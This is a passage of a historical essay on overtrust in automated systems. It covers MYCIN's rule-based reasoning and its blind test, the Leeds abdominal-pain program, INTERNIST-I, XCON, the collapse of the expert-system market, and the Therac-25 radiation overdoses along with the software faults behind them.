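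All four cases are also false alarms, so they don't show whether officers would notice an attack that the computer had missed, as the Patriot missile system missed one in 1991. They also don't show whether people so used to rejecting alarms would accept a true one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if false data had come first.

Four successes out of four are weaker evidence of reliability here than they would be in a field where failures leave records. If officers had believed one of these alarms and started a nuclear war, there might have been few survivors and no Senate report about it.

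## Medical expert systems, 1972 to 1994

Like the missile-warning officers, doctors can check a program against evidence that has not passed through it, in their case by examining the patient. Few doctors are known to have overtrusted the early medical expert systems, mainly because few doctors used them. These programs still matter for McCarthy's prediction because MYCIN was his main example of how much a program leaves to its user, and because the wider market for expert systems boomed and collapsed within about ten years.

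### How MYCIN worked

In spring 1972, a group of Stanford doctors and computer scientists began work on MYCIN, a program that gave advice on treating bacterial infections of the blood and, later, meningitis. Edward Shortliffe wrote the first version for his doctoral thesis, working closely with Bruce Buchanan, who later answered Weizenbaum's book by arguing that a program is less dangerous if it can explain its reasoning. In his foreword to Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book about the project, Allen Newell called MYCIN the "granddaddy of expert systems". The Stanford laboratory itself gave that distinction to DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Lederberg had worked on.

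Doctors often have to treat a serious infection before the laboratory has identified the organism, so they choose drugs from partial clues. MYCIN asked about those clues one at a time, usually in fifty or more questions. It then listed the likely organisms and recommended a drug and a dose. Its medical knowledge was in rules, about 200 at first and nearly 500 by 1978. Rule 036, which van Melle (1978) printed in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, amounts to this:

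> IF the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold the violet dye of a standard laboratory stain),
> AND it is shaped like a rod,
> AND it grows without oxygen,
> THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). Once MYCIN had evidence for *Bacteroides*, it could use another rule to rank the drugs. Shortliffe (1976) also gave that rule in *Details of the Consultation System*, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol at the top of the list.

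MYCIN started from the question it had to answer and worked backwards through the rules until it reached something only the doctor could supply. One of van Melle's examples runs as follows:

1. The program has to decide whether an organism needs treatment. Rule 090 requires, among other things, that the organism be causing significant disease.
2. Rule 032 supports that conclusion at 0.9 if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the organism is not a contaminant, meaning that it did not get into the sample by accident.
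3. Rule 039 gives weak evidence of contamination, at 0.4, if the organism is gram-positive, it came from a blood sample, and someone added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to the sample.
4. No rule can establish whether anyone added penicillinase, so the program asks the doctor.

A doctor who wondered why this mattered could type WHY, and MYCIN would display Rule 039. Typing WHY again brought up Rule 032, and then Rule 090. Like ELIZA, MYCIN produced its English by simple text manipulation, but a doctor could trace each conclusion back to a rule and dispute it.

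### Combining uncertain evidence

MYCIN treated a rule's conditions as only as certain as the weakest of them. Suppose the laboratory is certain about the stain (1.0), fairly sure of the shape (0.8) and less sure that the organism grows without oxygen (0.7). MYCIN takes the lowest number and multiplies it by the rule's own factor, so Rule 036 supports *Bacteroides* at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If a second rule supports *Bacteroides* at 0.4, the program combines the two factors *x* and *y* like this:

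$$x + y(1-x) = 0.42 + 0.4\,(1-0.42) = 0.652$$

The second rule closes 40 per cent of the gap between 0.42 and certainty. Applying the rules in the other order gives the same result.

Evidence that pointed in opposite directions caused trouble. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the 1984 book, explains that the program originally totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately and subtracted one from the other. Eight or nine rules in favour might bring the total to 0.999. A single rule against, at 0.8, would cut that to 0.199. MYCIN disregarded anything at or below 0.2, so one rule could cancel all the others, and this occasionally led the program to wrong conclusions. In about 1977 van Melle changed the formula for factors of opposite sign to

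$$\frac{x+y}{1-\min(|x|,|y|)}$$

which gives 0.199/0.2, or 0.995, in the same example. This is the sort of correction McCarthy expected. The builders saw bad results, traced them to an assumption in the program and replaced it.

MYCIN's builders did not correct another weakness. Ten rules that each give a conclusion weak support of 0.2 combine to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, which looks like near certainty. That may be reasonable if the ten clues are independent, but if they all reflect the same fact, the program has counted it ten times. The builders thought this did little harm in MYCIN, which aimed to cover several likely organisms and did not have to pick the single best diagnosis. They accepted that the method might fail in other fields, but programmers elsewhere adopted it widely. Heckerman and Shortliffe later described its limitations in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* and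 favoured a method grounded in probability theory.

### The blind test

The best evidence for MYCIN's ability is a test by Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know how MYCIN handled meningitis picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each read the case summaries and prescribed treatment. MYCIN's advice and the treatment each patient had actually received brought the total to ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions judged every prescription without knowing who had written it or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

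| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
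| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, which is weak evidence that it prescribed better than Stanford's specialists. The test is good evidence that it prescribed about as well as they did for cases like these. MYCIN also prescribed drugs more sparingly than the county hospital's doctors, who gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

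A score of 65 per cent also means that the judges rejected about a third of MYCIN's prescriptions. Many of the rejections reflected disagreement among the judges. In one case MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Experts who disagree this much can't supply a clear standard for deciding when a program is wrong, which is one reason errors in medical advice can be harder to recognise than a false missile warning.

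The design limited what the evaluation could show about overtrust. Every patient had meningitis, and a doctor had already written up the history and test results. The evaluation therefore could not show what MYCIN would do with a patient outside its field, or whether an ordinary doctor would notice. Yu and colleagues called for further study in a clinical setting and left open how the program would affect patients' care.

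### Why doctors never used it

MYCIN did not enter routine use, and its builders explained why in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the 1984 book. To consult the program, a doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to dozens of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. On a busy day a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, although studies had shown that they often chose badly.

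From late 1978, MYCIN's builders kept it only for demonstrations and student projects, because two of the doctors who supplied its medical knowledge were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to work on new problems. Within five years its knowledge was badly out of date, because a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections. If a hospital had still been using the program, it would have printed its 1978 recommendations in the same format as before, and a doctor who relied on it to keep up with new drugs would have had no warning that the advice was outdated.

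Shortliffe's group applied these lessons to ONCOCIN, a program that helped doctors follow experimental chemotherapy plans. It went into limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. Doctors spent five to seven minutes entering their findings on a screen that looked like the paper form they already had to complete. They could change the recommended treatment before accepting it. In a survey the group conducted in 1980, doctors rated the ability to explain its advice as the most important requirement for such a program. That supports Buchanan's view of what users want, but it doesn't show that explanations help doctors catch more errors. The builders acknowledged that they had been unable to test whether explanations made a difference in practice.

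### The cholera patient

In his 1983 lecture, McCarthy called expert systems brittle and described what MYCIN lacked. The kinds of thing it could hold information about included bacteria, symptoms, tests, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Users answered many questions about each patient, but the program never compared one patient with another, so it would have been hard to make it learn from its cases. It also gave no prognosis, so a doctor could not ask it what would happen if she gave a patient penicillin, or when the patient might go home.

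McCarthy's main example was cholera. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die first, because cholera kills by draining the body of fluid. MYCIN could not represent simultaneous processes, such as the antibiotic killing the bacteria while diarrhoea dehydrated the patient. McCarthy described representing such processes as a major unsolved problem for AI in general.

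MYCIN's response to cholera was more dangerous than its response to Legionnaires' disease. Doctors came to understand the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, so when a user typed in its name, MYCIN rejected the entry as unrecognised and the doctor had to look elsewhere for help. Cholera was on the program's list, so the doctor received a normal-looking prescription that left out the most urgent part of the treatment.

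McCarthy did not think many doctors would be fooled. A physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. He thought MYCIN could manage fairly well without common sense, as long as the doctor had some and knew what the program could not do. He had asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with home computers. Some thought it would be, if the information could be kept current. Others thought the program was far from ready, because it could not detect its own limitations.

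He suspected that the second group underrated doctors. He remarked that programmers always come to believe their users are idiots, and this habit might partly explain why the group thought MYCIN would mislead physicians. But he allowed that a program might need some common sense to be useful even in this narrow field, and when a questioner pressed him, he said the answer was "not clear in the Mycin case".

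The example does not settle the question either, because cholera is an easy test of a user. Its symptom is obvious, and every doctor has learned about the disease. An obsolete drug or a rare interaction between two diseases would be much harder to spot, and doctors would most want advice in such cases. A doctor who knows less about a subject has more to gain from the program but is also less able to tell when it has left something out.

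### Collins on silent repair

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that expert systems seem to hold an expert's knowledge because the people around them keep filling the gaps without noticing. For example, a pocket calculator converts a height of 69 inches to 175.26 centimetres. The user knows that people don't report height to a tenth of a millimetre, so rounds the figure to 175 and gives the calculator credit for the answer. Collins thought that people acquire this kind of knowledge by living in a society, and that neither an expert nor a programmer can write all of it down.

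If he was right, tests by skilled users will make a program look more reliable than it is. A specialist who gets odd advice about cholera adds the missing fluids, the patient recovers, and the program seems to have worked. If a less experienced user follows the same advice exactly, the patient may die. Specialists who silently fix the advice can also delay the correction McCarthy predicted, because they prevent the bad outcomes that would have exposed the fault.

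McCarthy replied to Collins's chapter in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection that Brian Bloomfield edited in 1987. He was scornful of most of the book but liked this chapter better than the rest. The chapter sorts expert systems into four levels. Systems at the first level put a rule book on a computer, and those at the second add rules of thumb from experts but leave a person to decide. Systems at the third level act on their own, and those at the fourth have common sense.

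Collins's chapter also described a cricket match in which one side accidentally fielded an extra man and nobody noticed until much later. The rules did not cover this, so the official had to consider what was fair, what the players and spectators would accept as fair, and how to keep the game going. McCarthy agreed that adding more rules would not solve the problem, but disagreed that computers could therefore never solve it. Researchers were developing ways to formalise contexts and to draw conclusions that a program could withdraw when it learned more. He admitted that these might not work, but nobody had shown that common sense could not be formalised, and he told critics, "If you want to show something is impossible you have to prove theorems". Until then, he suggested, they could help by describing the easiest task they thought a computer couldn't do.

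McCarthy had the stronger case, because a long record of failure does not prove impossibility, and Collins had an intuition and some good examples but no proof. But they were arguing about future programs, and they nearly agreed about the programs of the 1980s. In his account of MYCIN, McCarthy says that the physician is supposed to supply the common sense. He did not consider in the lecture that physicians may do this without realising it, and may then trust the program more than they should.

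### Abdominal pain in Leeds

The strongest evidence that doctors neglected useful programs comes from a simpler program, which F. T. de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, built in the early 1970s to help diagnose sudden abdominal pain. Surgeons have difficulty deciding which patients need an operation. An inflamed appendix may burst if they wait too long, but if they operate too readily, they cut open patients with nothing seriously wrong.

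De Dombal did not write rules. His team counted how often each symptom had occurred in earlier patients with each disease, and the program applied Bayes' theorem:

$$P(D \mid s_1,\dots,s_n) \propto P(D)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(s_i \mid D)$$

The probability that a patient has a disease *D* is proportional to how common the disease is, multiplied by how often patients with *D* have each of the patient's symptoms *s*. Multiplying these frequencies assumes that the symptoms are independent of one another among patients with the same disease, which is rarely quite true.

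In a 1974 report in the *British Medical Journal*, de Dombal and his colleagues compared the program with the most senior doctor to see each of 552 patients. The program's diagnosis was right 91.5 per cent of the time and the doctor's 81.2 per cent. The doctors also improved during the trial. The share of inflamed appendixes that burst before the operation fell from 36 to 4 per cent, and the rate of unnecessary operations also fell sharply. This combination is convincing because surgeons who had merely become more willing to operate would have had fewer burst appendixes but more unnecessary operations. After the trial ended, both rates rose back towards their old levels.

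A larger study in 1986 covered 16,737 patients at eight British hospitals. Doctors' initial diagnoses were right 45.6 per cent of the time before they used the program and 65.3 per cent with it. The proportion of appendixes that burst fell by about half. Yet the program did not become a standard part of emergency care in Britain.

This may have been underuse on a large scale, but the doctors in the 1986 study had also filled in a structured form for each patient and received regular reports on their own accuracy. Both could have improved their diagnoses without the computer. With the form, for example, a doctor who must tick a box for every important symptom is less likely to forget to ask about it. The hospitals had good evidence that the whole package worked but much weaker evidence that the program itself helped, so a hospital that used the form without the computer might have lost little.

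The program's figures came from patients in Leeds, and it was considerably less accurate when Danish surgeons tried it in Copenhagen. Symptoms and diseases occur in different proportions in different places, and doctors may use different words for them. The program's output would not have shown the Danish surgeons that its probabilities were based on patients in Leeds.

### INTERNIST-I and the four programs of 1994

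MYCIN and the Leeds program each covered a small part of medicine, but INTERNIST-I, from the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover nearly all of internal medicine. It drew largely on the knowledge of one eminent physician, Jack Myers, and included about 500 diseases. For each disease, it listed the possible findings with two numbers, one for how strongly the finding suggested the disease and one for how often patients with the disease had it. The program scored each disease by adding points for findings the disease explained and subtracting points for findings it did not explain and for expected findings that were absent.

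Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers tested INTERNIST-I on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as teaching exercises, and reported the results in the same journal in 1982. The cases contained 43 confirmed diagnoses. INTERNIST-I found 25 of them (58 per cent), the hospital doctors who had treated the patients found 28 (65 per cent), and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal found 35 (81 per cent). The program's makers concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use. It could not reason about anatomy or about the order in which symptoms appeared, sometimes attributed findings to the wrong cause, and could not explain how it had reached its answer.

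In the mid-1980s, *Mind Games*, a hostile article in the magazine *Processed World*, listed the applications that people expected to be everywhere soon, including medical programs such as CADUCEUS, the planned successor to INTERNIST-I. The Pittsburgh group took a more modest approach and turned its database into QMR, a reference tool that doctors could search for ideas. In 1990, Miller and a colleague announced the demise of what they called the "Greek Oracle" model, in which the doctor types in the facts and waits for the computer's answer.

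By then several diagnostic programs were on the market. Eta Berner and colleagues compared four of them, Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1994. Ten expert clinicians supplied 105 difficult cases. Depending on the program and the measure:

- the correct diagnosis appeared on the program's list in 52 to 71 per cent of cases;
- between 19 and 37 per cent of the diagnoses on a list were relevant, so a list of twenty would contain roughly four to seven worth considering;
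- the lists included, on average, fewer than half the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable;
- each program also offered about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant.

The journal's editor, Jerome Kassirer, gave the programs a grade of C. The last result is the best argument for using them, since a doctor who is stuck may need only one good idea. The first shows how a doctor could overtrust them. A doctor who stopped looking for any disease that wasn't on the list would have missed the right diagnosis in between 29 and 48 per cent of these cases. Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs suited physicians who could pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the others. Their experiment had led them to the same proviso about the user that McCarthy had made. They did not test whether doctors could do this, and researchers got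 evidence from large numbers of doctors at work only much later, when hospitals installed computer aids for mammograms and sepsis.

### The boom

The market for expert systems outside medicine grew much faster than the evidence that they worked. Businesses bought them to check insurance applications, plan production and find faults in locomotives. According to Processed World, forecasters expected AI sales of $2.8 billion a year by 1990. A Californian company promised ordinary buyers that its programs would help them read an opponent in a negotiation or manage their staff. In 1983 the American military's research agency announced a five-year, $600 million programme to produce self-driving tanks and an automated assistant for pilots.

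In *The Fifth Generation*, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck predicted that the "burden of producing the future knowledge of the world" would pass from human heads to machines. They described a robot that would keep old people company and never tire of their stories, and looked forward to "mechanical" doctors, which some patients already preferred to talk to. Their chapter on defence described weapons systems with "zero probability of error". No expert system had come near that standard, and MYCIN's success on ten selected cases did not show otherwise.

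Weizenbaum attacked these claims in The New York Review of Books. He pointed out that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had announced in 1958 that machines which think, learn and create already existed, so the most ambitious promises of 1983 were 25 years old. He also objected to the idea that computers produce knowledge. A computer that adds 2 and 5 transforms information and loses some of it, because nobody can tell from the answer, 7, which numbers went in, or even that it came from an addition.

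His main worry, as in 1976, was about people. He thought that whether computers came to decide what people should value depended less on the technology than on how willing people were to give up that decision for convenience. When patients said they preferred a computer to a doctor, nobody seemed to ask what was wrong with the doctors. That is a good question, and making the program more accurate would not answer it. As a forecast about expert systems, though, his review overestimated their appeal. The doctors at Stanford had found MYCIN inconvenient and had shown no sign of deferring to it.

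Some claims of success proved exaggerated when people checked them. PROSPECTOR, a program that advised geologists, was famous for discovering a molybdenum deposit. Processed World quoted *Fortune*'s later admission that people made the initial discovery and the program then found more ore.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

XCON was the most convincing commercial success among expert systems. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it for Digital Equipment, which built VAX computers to order from thousands of parts. A salesman could easily leave out a cable or choose a cabinet that was too small. XCON took the order, added what was missing and worked out where each part should go. The company began using it in 1980 and later estimated that its configuration programs saved about $40 million a year.

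XCON met nearly all the conditions for quick correction. Someone had to build each computer from the program's plan, so a wrong plan usually became obvious when the parts did not fit. Digital paid for the mistake, and its staff could change the rules. Before the company adopted the program, experts spent an hour or two checking each of 50 trial configurations, and McDermott's team corrected the faulty rules that these checks revealed. Some staff also resisted the program instead of simply deferring to it. Arnold Kraft, the company's head of AI marketing, complained in 1984 that he had to fight colleagues "tooth and nail" because they feared for their jobs.

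But keeping XCON correct was expensive. Digital kept introducing new products, and each one could make old rules wrong. Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported in 1987 that XCON had about 6,200 rules and that roughly half of them changed every year. That is about twelve changes every working day. People had advertised separate rules as easy to add and remove, but with thousands of them a programmer could no longer foresee how a new rule would interact with the old ones, and Digital had to develop a new method for organising them. Weizenbaum had correctly predicted that large programs would become hard to understand and alter, but Digital found the work worth paying for. A company with a slower-moving business or a smaller budget might have stopped updating the rules and gone on using the program.

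### The collapse

In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers on which many expert systems ran, collapsed because cheaper workstations could now do the same work. One of the leading makers went bankrupt that year, and others followed or shrank. Military funding for AI also fell. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had alarmed Feigenbaum and McCorduck, ended in 1992 without producing the thinking machines its planners had promised.

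Within a year or so of McCarthy's prediction in May 1986, investors and customers who had expected too much of expert systems lost money and changed their minds. They were correcting their forecasts about an industry, whereas McCarthy's prediction concerned someone who relies on a particular program's output. A bank could sell its AI shares in 1987 and still follow a bad lending program.

The best evidence on why companies gave up their programs is T. Grandon Gill's 1995 survey, *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* Gill traced nearly a hundred commercial systems from the early and middle 1980s. By 1992 about a third were still in active use, and most of the rest had fallen into disuse. Usually the developers had left, users had never accepted the program, nobody had arranged for its maintenance, or the company had changed its priorities. Technical failure was seldom the reason.

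When a company drops a program because its only programmer has resigned, it does not learn whether the program's advice was good. In terms of the six dates for a correction, it has stopped any errors without recognising them. It may even have discarded a program that did better than the people who took over its work, and so replaced overtrust with underuse. Abandoning a program counts as correcting overtrust only when people do so because they have compared its output with the facts, and Gill found little sign that they had.

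After the collapse, companies kept writing experts' rules into ordinary programs for pricing, credit and administration, under less glamorous names. Those programs rarely had anything like MYCIN's WHY command, so a clerk who doubted a result usually could not ask to see the rule behind it.

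## Therac-25 and the Patriot missile, 1985 to 1991

In May 1986, McCarthy claimed that misplaced faith in the space shuttle's booster seals had done more harm than misplaced faith in computer programs. By then, a cancer-treatment machine called the Therac-25 had given five patients massive overdoses of radiation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had declared the machine defective three weeks before McCarthy made his claim. The claim was still true, since the overdoses had killed only one patient at that point. Two more of the machine's patients died over the next year.

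A doctor using MYCIN read its advice and wrote the prescription herself, but the Therac-25's program moved the machine's parts and switched on the beam. The operator sat outside a shielded room and relied on a display controlled by the same program to learn what dose the patient had received. In 1991 the crew of a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia similarly depended on their computer, which calculated where the radar should search for an incoming missile.

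### How the Therac-25 worked

Nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is based on lawsuits, letters and government files. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, had the machine ready for sale in late 1982. Hospitals installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada.

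The Therac-25 fired a beam of electrons. For a shallow tumour, magnets spread the narrow beam over the treatment area. For a deeper one, the electrons struck a metal target and produced X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out. The filter absorbed so much of the radiation that the machine needed about 100 times as much electron current for X-rays as for electron treatment.

A turntable moved the right equipment for each kind of treatment into the beam's path. In a third position, where the beam was supposed to stay off, it held a mirror and an ordinary light so that the operator could see where the beam would fall on the patient. If the beam came on at X-ray strength without the target and filter in place, a patient could receive many times the intended dose in less than a second.

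An earlier model, the Therac-20, prevented this with separate circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically stop a machine from running when its parts are in the wrong place. AECL left many of these safeguards off the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written that software over several years, starting from routines for an older machine, the Therac-6. AECL had also reused some routines from the Therac-20.

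### The six overdoses

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (the rad was the unit of absorbed radiation that hospitals then used). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. The same dose to a small area is less deadly, but the Therac-25 sometimes delivered more than 15,000 rads.

| Date and place | Estimated dose, in rads | What happened to the patient | First explanation |
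|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Her disease, or a normal reaction |
| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of her cancer in November; would have needed a new hip | A faulty switch |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower | Survived with scars and a minor disability | "Cause unknown" |
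| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Partly paralysed; died of the overdose after five months | Electric shock |
| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 when AECL repeated the fault | Died of the overdose on 1 May | Software |
| 17 January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Already terminally ill; died in April of complications related to the overdose | Software |

The patient in Marietta felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician that he had burned her, but he replied that this was impossible. About two weeks later the clinic's physicist, Tim Still, saw a red patch on her back that matched the one on her chest, as though a burn had gone through her. He asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Its engineers called back three days later to say it could not. The clinic went on treating her with the same machine,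 and its director of radiation oncology later explained that the staff had never seen an overdose of that size.

In Hamilton the machine stopped after five seconds and the display showed that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed P, for "proceed", and the same thing happened. After five attempts the machine shut down completely. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day without incident.

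The first Yakima patient developed red stripes on her hip. The staff suspected the slotted trays they used to shape the beam, but had already thrown them away. They also X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. When the hospital wrote to AECL in January 1986, a technical supervisor replied with two pages of reasons the machine could not have caused the injury. He added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage", although AECL had sent an engineer to Hamilton seven months earlier to investigate a similar injury.

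On 21 March an operator in Tyler typed *x*, for X-ray, when she meant *e*, for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return until she reached the bottom of the screen. The display showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready. She turned it on, and the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". According to the display, the patient had received 6 of the 202 units of radiation she had requested, so she pressed P to proceed.

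The patient had felt as though someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the second dose hit his arm. He pounded on the door until the operator opened it. Normally she could have seen and heard him, but that day the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

The Therac-25 measured radiation with ion chambers, which count the electric charges that a beam knocks loose in a gas. An intense, unspread beam saturated the chambers, so the display showed a dose that was far too low when the actual dose was enormous. This false reading was worse than no reading because it gave the operator a reason to treat the patient again.

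### Malfunction 54

Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine in Tyler but could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled asking whether anyone had reported other overexposures, and AECL's staff told him they knew of none. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found no sign of one, and the hospital started using the machine again on 7 April.

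Four days later the same operator corrected the same typing mistake while setting up treatment for a man with skin cancer on his face. The machine made a loud noise, Malfunction 54 appeared, and she heard the patient moaning through the repaired intercom. This time Hager took the machine out of service at once and began his own investigation.

The operator remembered exactly what she had done, and she and Hager repeated her steps over and over until the message appeared. The fault occurred only if someone corrected the entry quickly, as a person does after typing hundreds of prescriptions. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will.

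Hager then measured the dose himself. His first reading was 804 rads, but he realised that his ion chamber had saturated. After adjusting his equipment, he found that the true dose was more than 4,000 rads. An AECL engineer rang the next day to say he still could not reproduce the fault, and Hager told him to type faster. AECL then reproduced the overdose on its own machine.

Like the missile-warning officers who checked their screens against the radars, Hager succeeded because he had a measurement independent of the suspect program. He also needed an operator whom nobody had dismissed or blamed. If the hospital had decided she had made a mistake, the investigation might have ended.

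### The timing fault

The program ran several tasks at once, and they passed information to each other through shared locations in memory. When the operator chose X-rays or electrons, the program stored the choice in two parts. One task used the first part to position the turntable, and another used the second part to set the beam. The Tyler accidents happened when the two tasks acted on different choices:

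1. The operator typed *x* and went on to the bottom of the screen. The program took this to mean that she had finished.
2. It began setting the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. During this wait it was meant to keep checking for changes to the prescription. It did so only while a marker in memory was switched on, and it switched the marker off after the first of several magnets. For the rest of the eight seconds it ignored changes.
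4. The operator moved the cursor up, changed *x* to *e* and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were over.
5. The turntable task read the new choice and moved to the electron position. The beam task never read it, so the beam kept its X-ray settings.
6. Nothing in the program compared the two. The screen displayed the operator's correction and told her that the beam was ready.

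A slow typist would have made the change after the magnets were set, and the program would have handled it correctly. Experienced operators were therefore the most likely to cause an overdose, because they typed quickly, and the fault was least likely to be found by an engineer testing the machine carefully.

AECL corrected the program by leaving the marker on until all the magnets were set. It also added a check that the cursor was still at the bottom of the screen, because the original program recorded only that the cursor had been there at some point.

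### The counter that returned to zero

The second Yakima overdose came from a different fault. The operator had rotated the turntable to its mirror position to check where the beam would fall. He then had to press a "set" button, or type a command, to bring the turntable back for treatment.

While the machine was getting ready, one routine ran several hundred times. On each pass it added 1 to a number called Class3, which a second routine used as a signal. If Class3 was anything other than zero, the second routine checked the turntable, and if it was zero, the routine skipped the check. The programmer had given Class3 a single byte of memory, which can hold values only from 0 to 255. After 255 it returned to 0, so on pass *n* its value was

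$$\text{Class3} = n \bmod 256.$$

The program therefore skipped the turntable check on every 256th pass. If the operator gave the "set" command at that moment, the program found no fault and turned on the full beam, with only a steel mirror between the beam and the patient.

Testing was a poor way to find this bug. At worst the button would have failed about once in 256 presses, and in practice probably much less often. Even at the worst rate, someone who tried it 100 times would have had a (255/256)¹⁰⁰, or 68 per cent, chance of seeing nothing wrong. AECL fixed the bug with a small change that made the program set Class3 to a fixed nonzero number instead of adding 1 each time.

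Nobody can be sure which fault caused the first three overdoses. Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought the Hamilton accident had probably happened in the same way as the second Yakima accident.

### Why people believed the machine was safe

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. The analysts left out programming errors because, they wrote, extensive testing had reduced them. They included computer failures, but apparently only those caused by faulty hardware. They put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, but justified neither figure. At Tyler, the program set the beam for the wrong mode twice in three weeks.

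Experience with the older machines also made the software seem safer than it was. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, found the reason on a Therac-20 that his centre used for teaching. Its fuses blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students arrived. After hearing about Tyler, he worked out that the students' odd ways of correcting their entries were setting off the same fault. On the Therac-20 it was only a nuisance, because separate circuits stopped the beam. These interlocks had hidden the fault for years, much as Collins thought skilled users hide the faults of an expert system. Once AECL removed the interlocks, the old routines were no longer harmless.

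Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, drew the general lesson that the safety of software depends on the machine and the people around it. A good record in one machine therefore proves little about another. This weakens Lederberg's rule that only experience can validate a program. The experience has to come from the conditions in which people will use the program, and someone has to investigate signs of error such as the blown fuses.

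Operators had their own reasons for trusting the machine. The operator at Tyler testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible because there were "so many safety mechanisms". Malfunction messages were common and almost always harmless. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 on some days, usually for doses that were too low. Many messages showed only a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that AECL had expected only its own developers to see these messages.

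Psychologists have since studied this kind of complacency in the laboratory. The operators were not foolish to ignore the messages, because if 40 messages a day mean nothing, ignoring the next one is nearly always right. NORAD's staff also dismissed thousands of harmless alarms, but they could check other sensors first, while a Therac-25 operator whose camera was unplugged had only the display.

The machine's design made the mistake easier to make. When AECL's program detected a minor problem, it paused the treatment, and the operator could resume it by pressing a single key. After a serious problem, the operator had to reset everything. AECL had classed Malfunction 54, which meant that the dose was either too high or too low, as minor. Before selling the first machine, AECL had also sped up data entry because operators complained about retyping each setting. They could then press return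 to accept the existing values, and skilled operators did so in seconds.

### Repairing the wrong part

The Hamilton accident was AECL's best early chance to find the software faults. Its engineers could not reproduce the overdose, but they suspected one of the three small switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer. If one switch failed, the computer could misread the position. They redesigned the switches, changed the software that read them, and told hospitals in September 1985 that the new system was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000). In its report to the FDA, AECL admitted it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

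This repair made matters worse in two ways. Until it was ready, AECL had told hospitals to look at the turntable and make sure it was in the right place before each treatment. Afterwards it told them they could stop. If Miller was right about Hamilton, that simple check would have prevented the second Yakima overdose, and AECL withdrew it because of a repair to a part that had probably not failed. (It would not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the electron position and the beam settings were wrong.)

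The claim also misled the staff at Yakima when their first patient developed her burn three months later. Their physicist wrote afterwards that with "such an improvement in safety" they had not believed the accelerator could have malfunctioned. In other accident investigations, Leveson (2017) has also seen people go on believing a calculated probability after an event, sometimes several, showed it was wrong.

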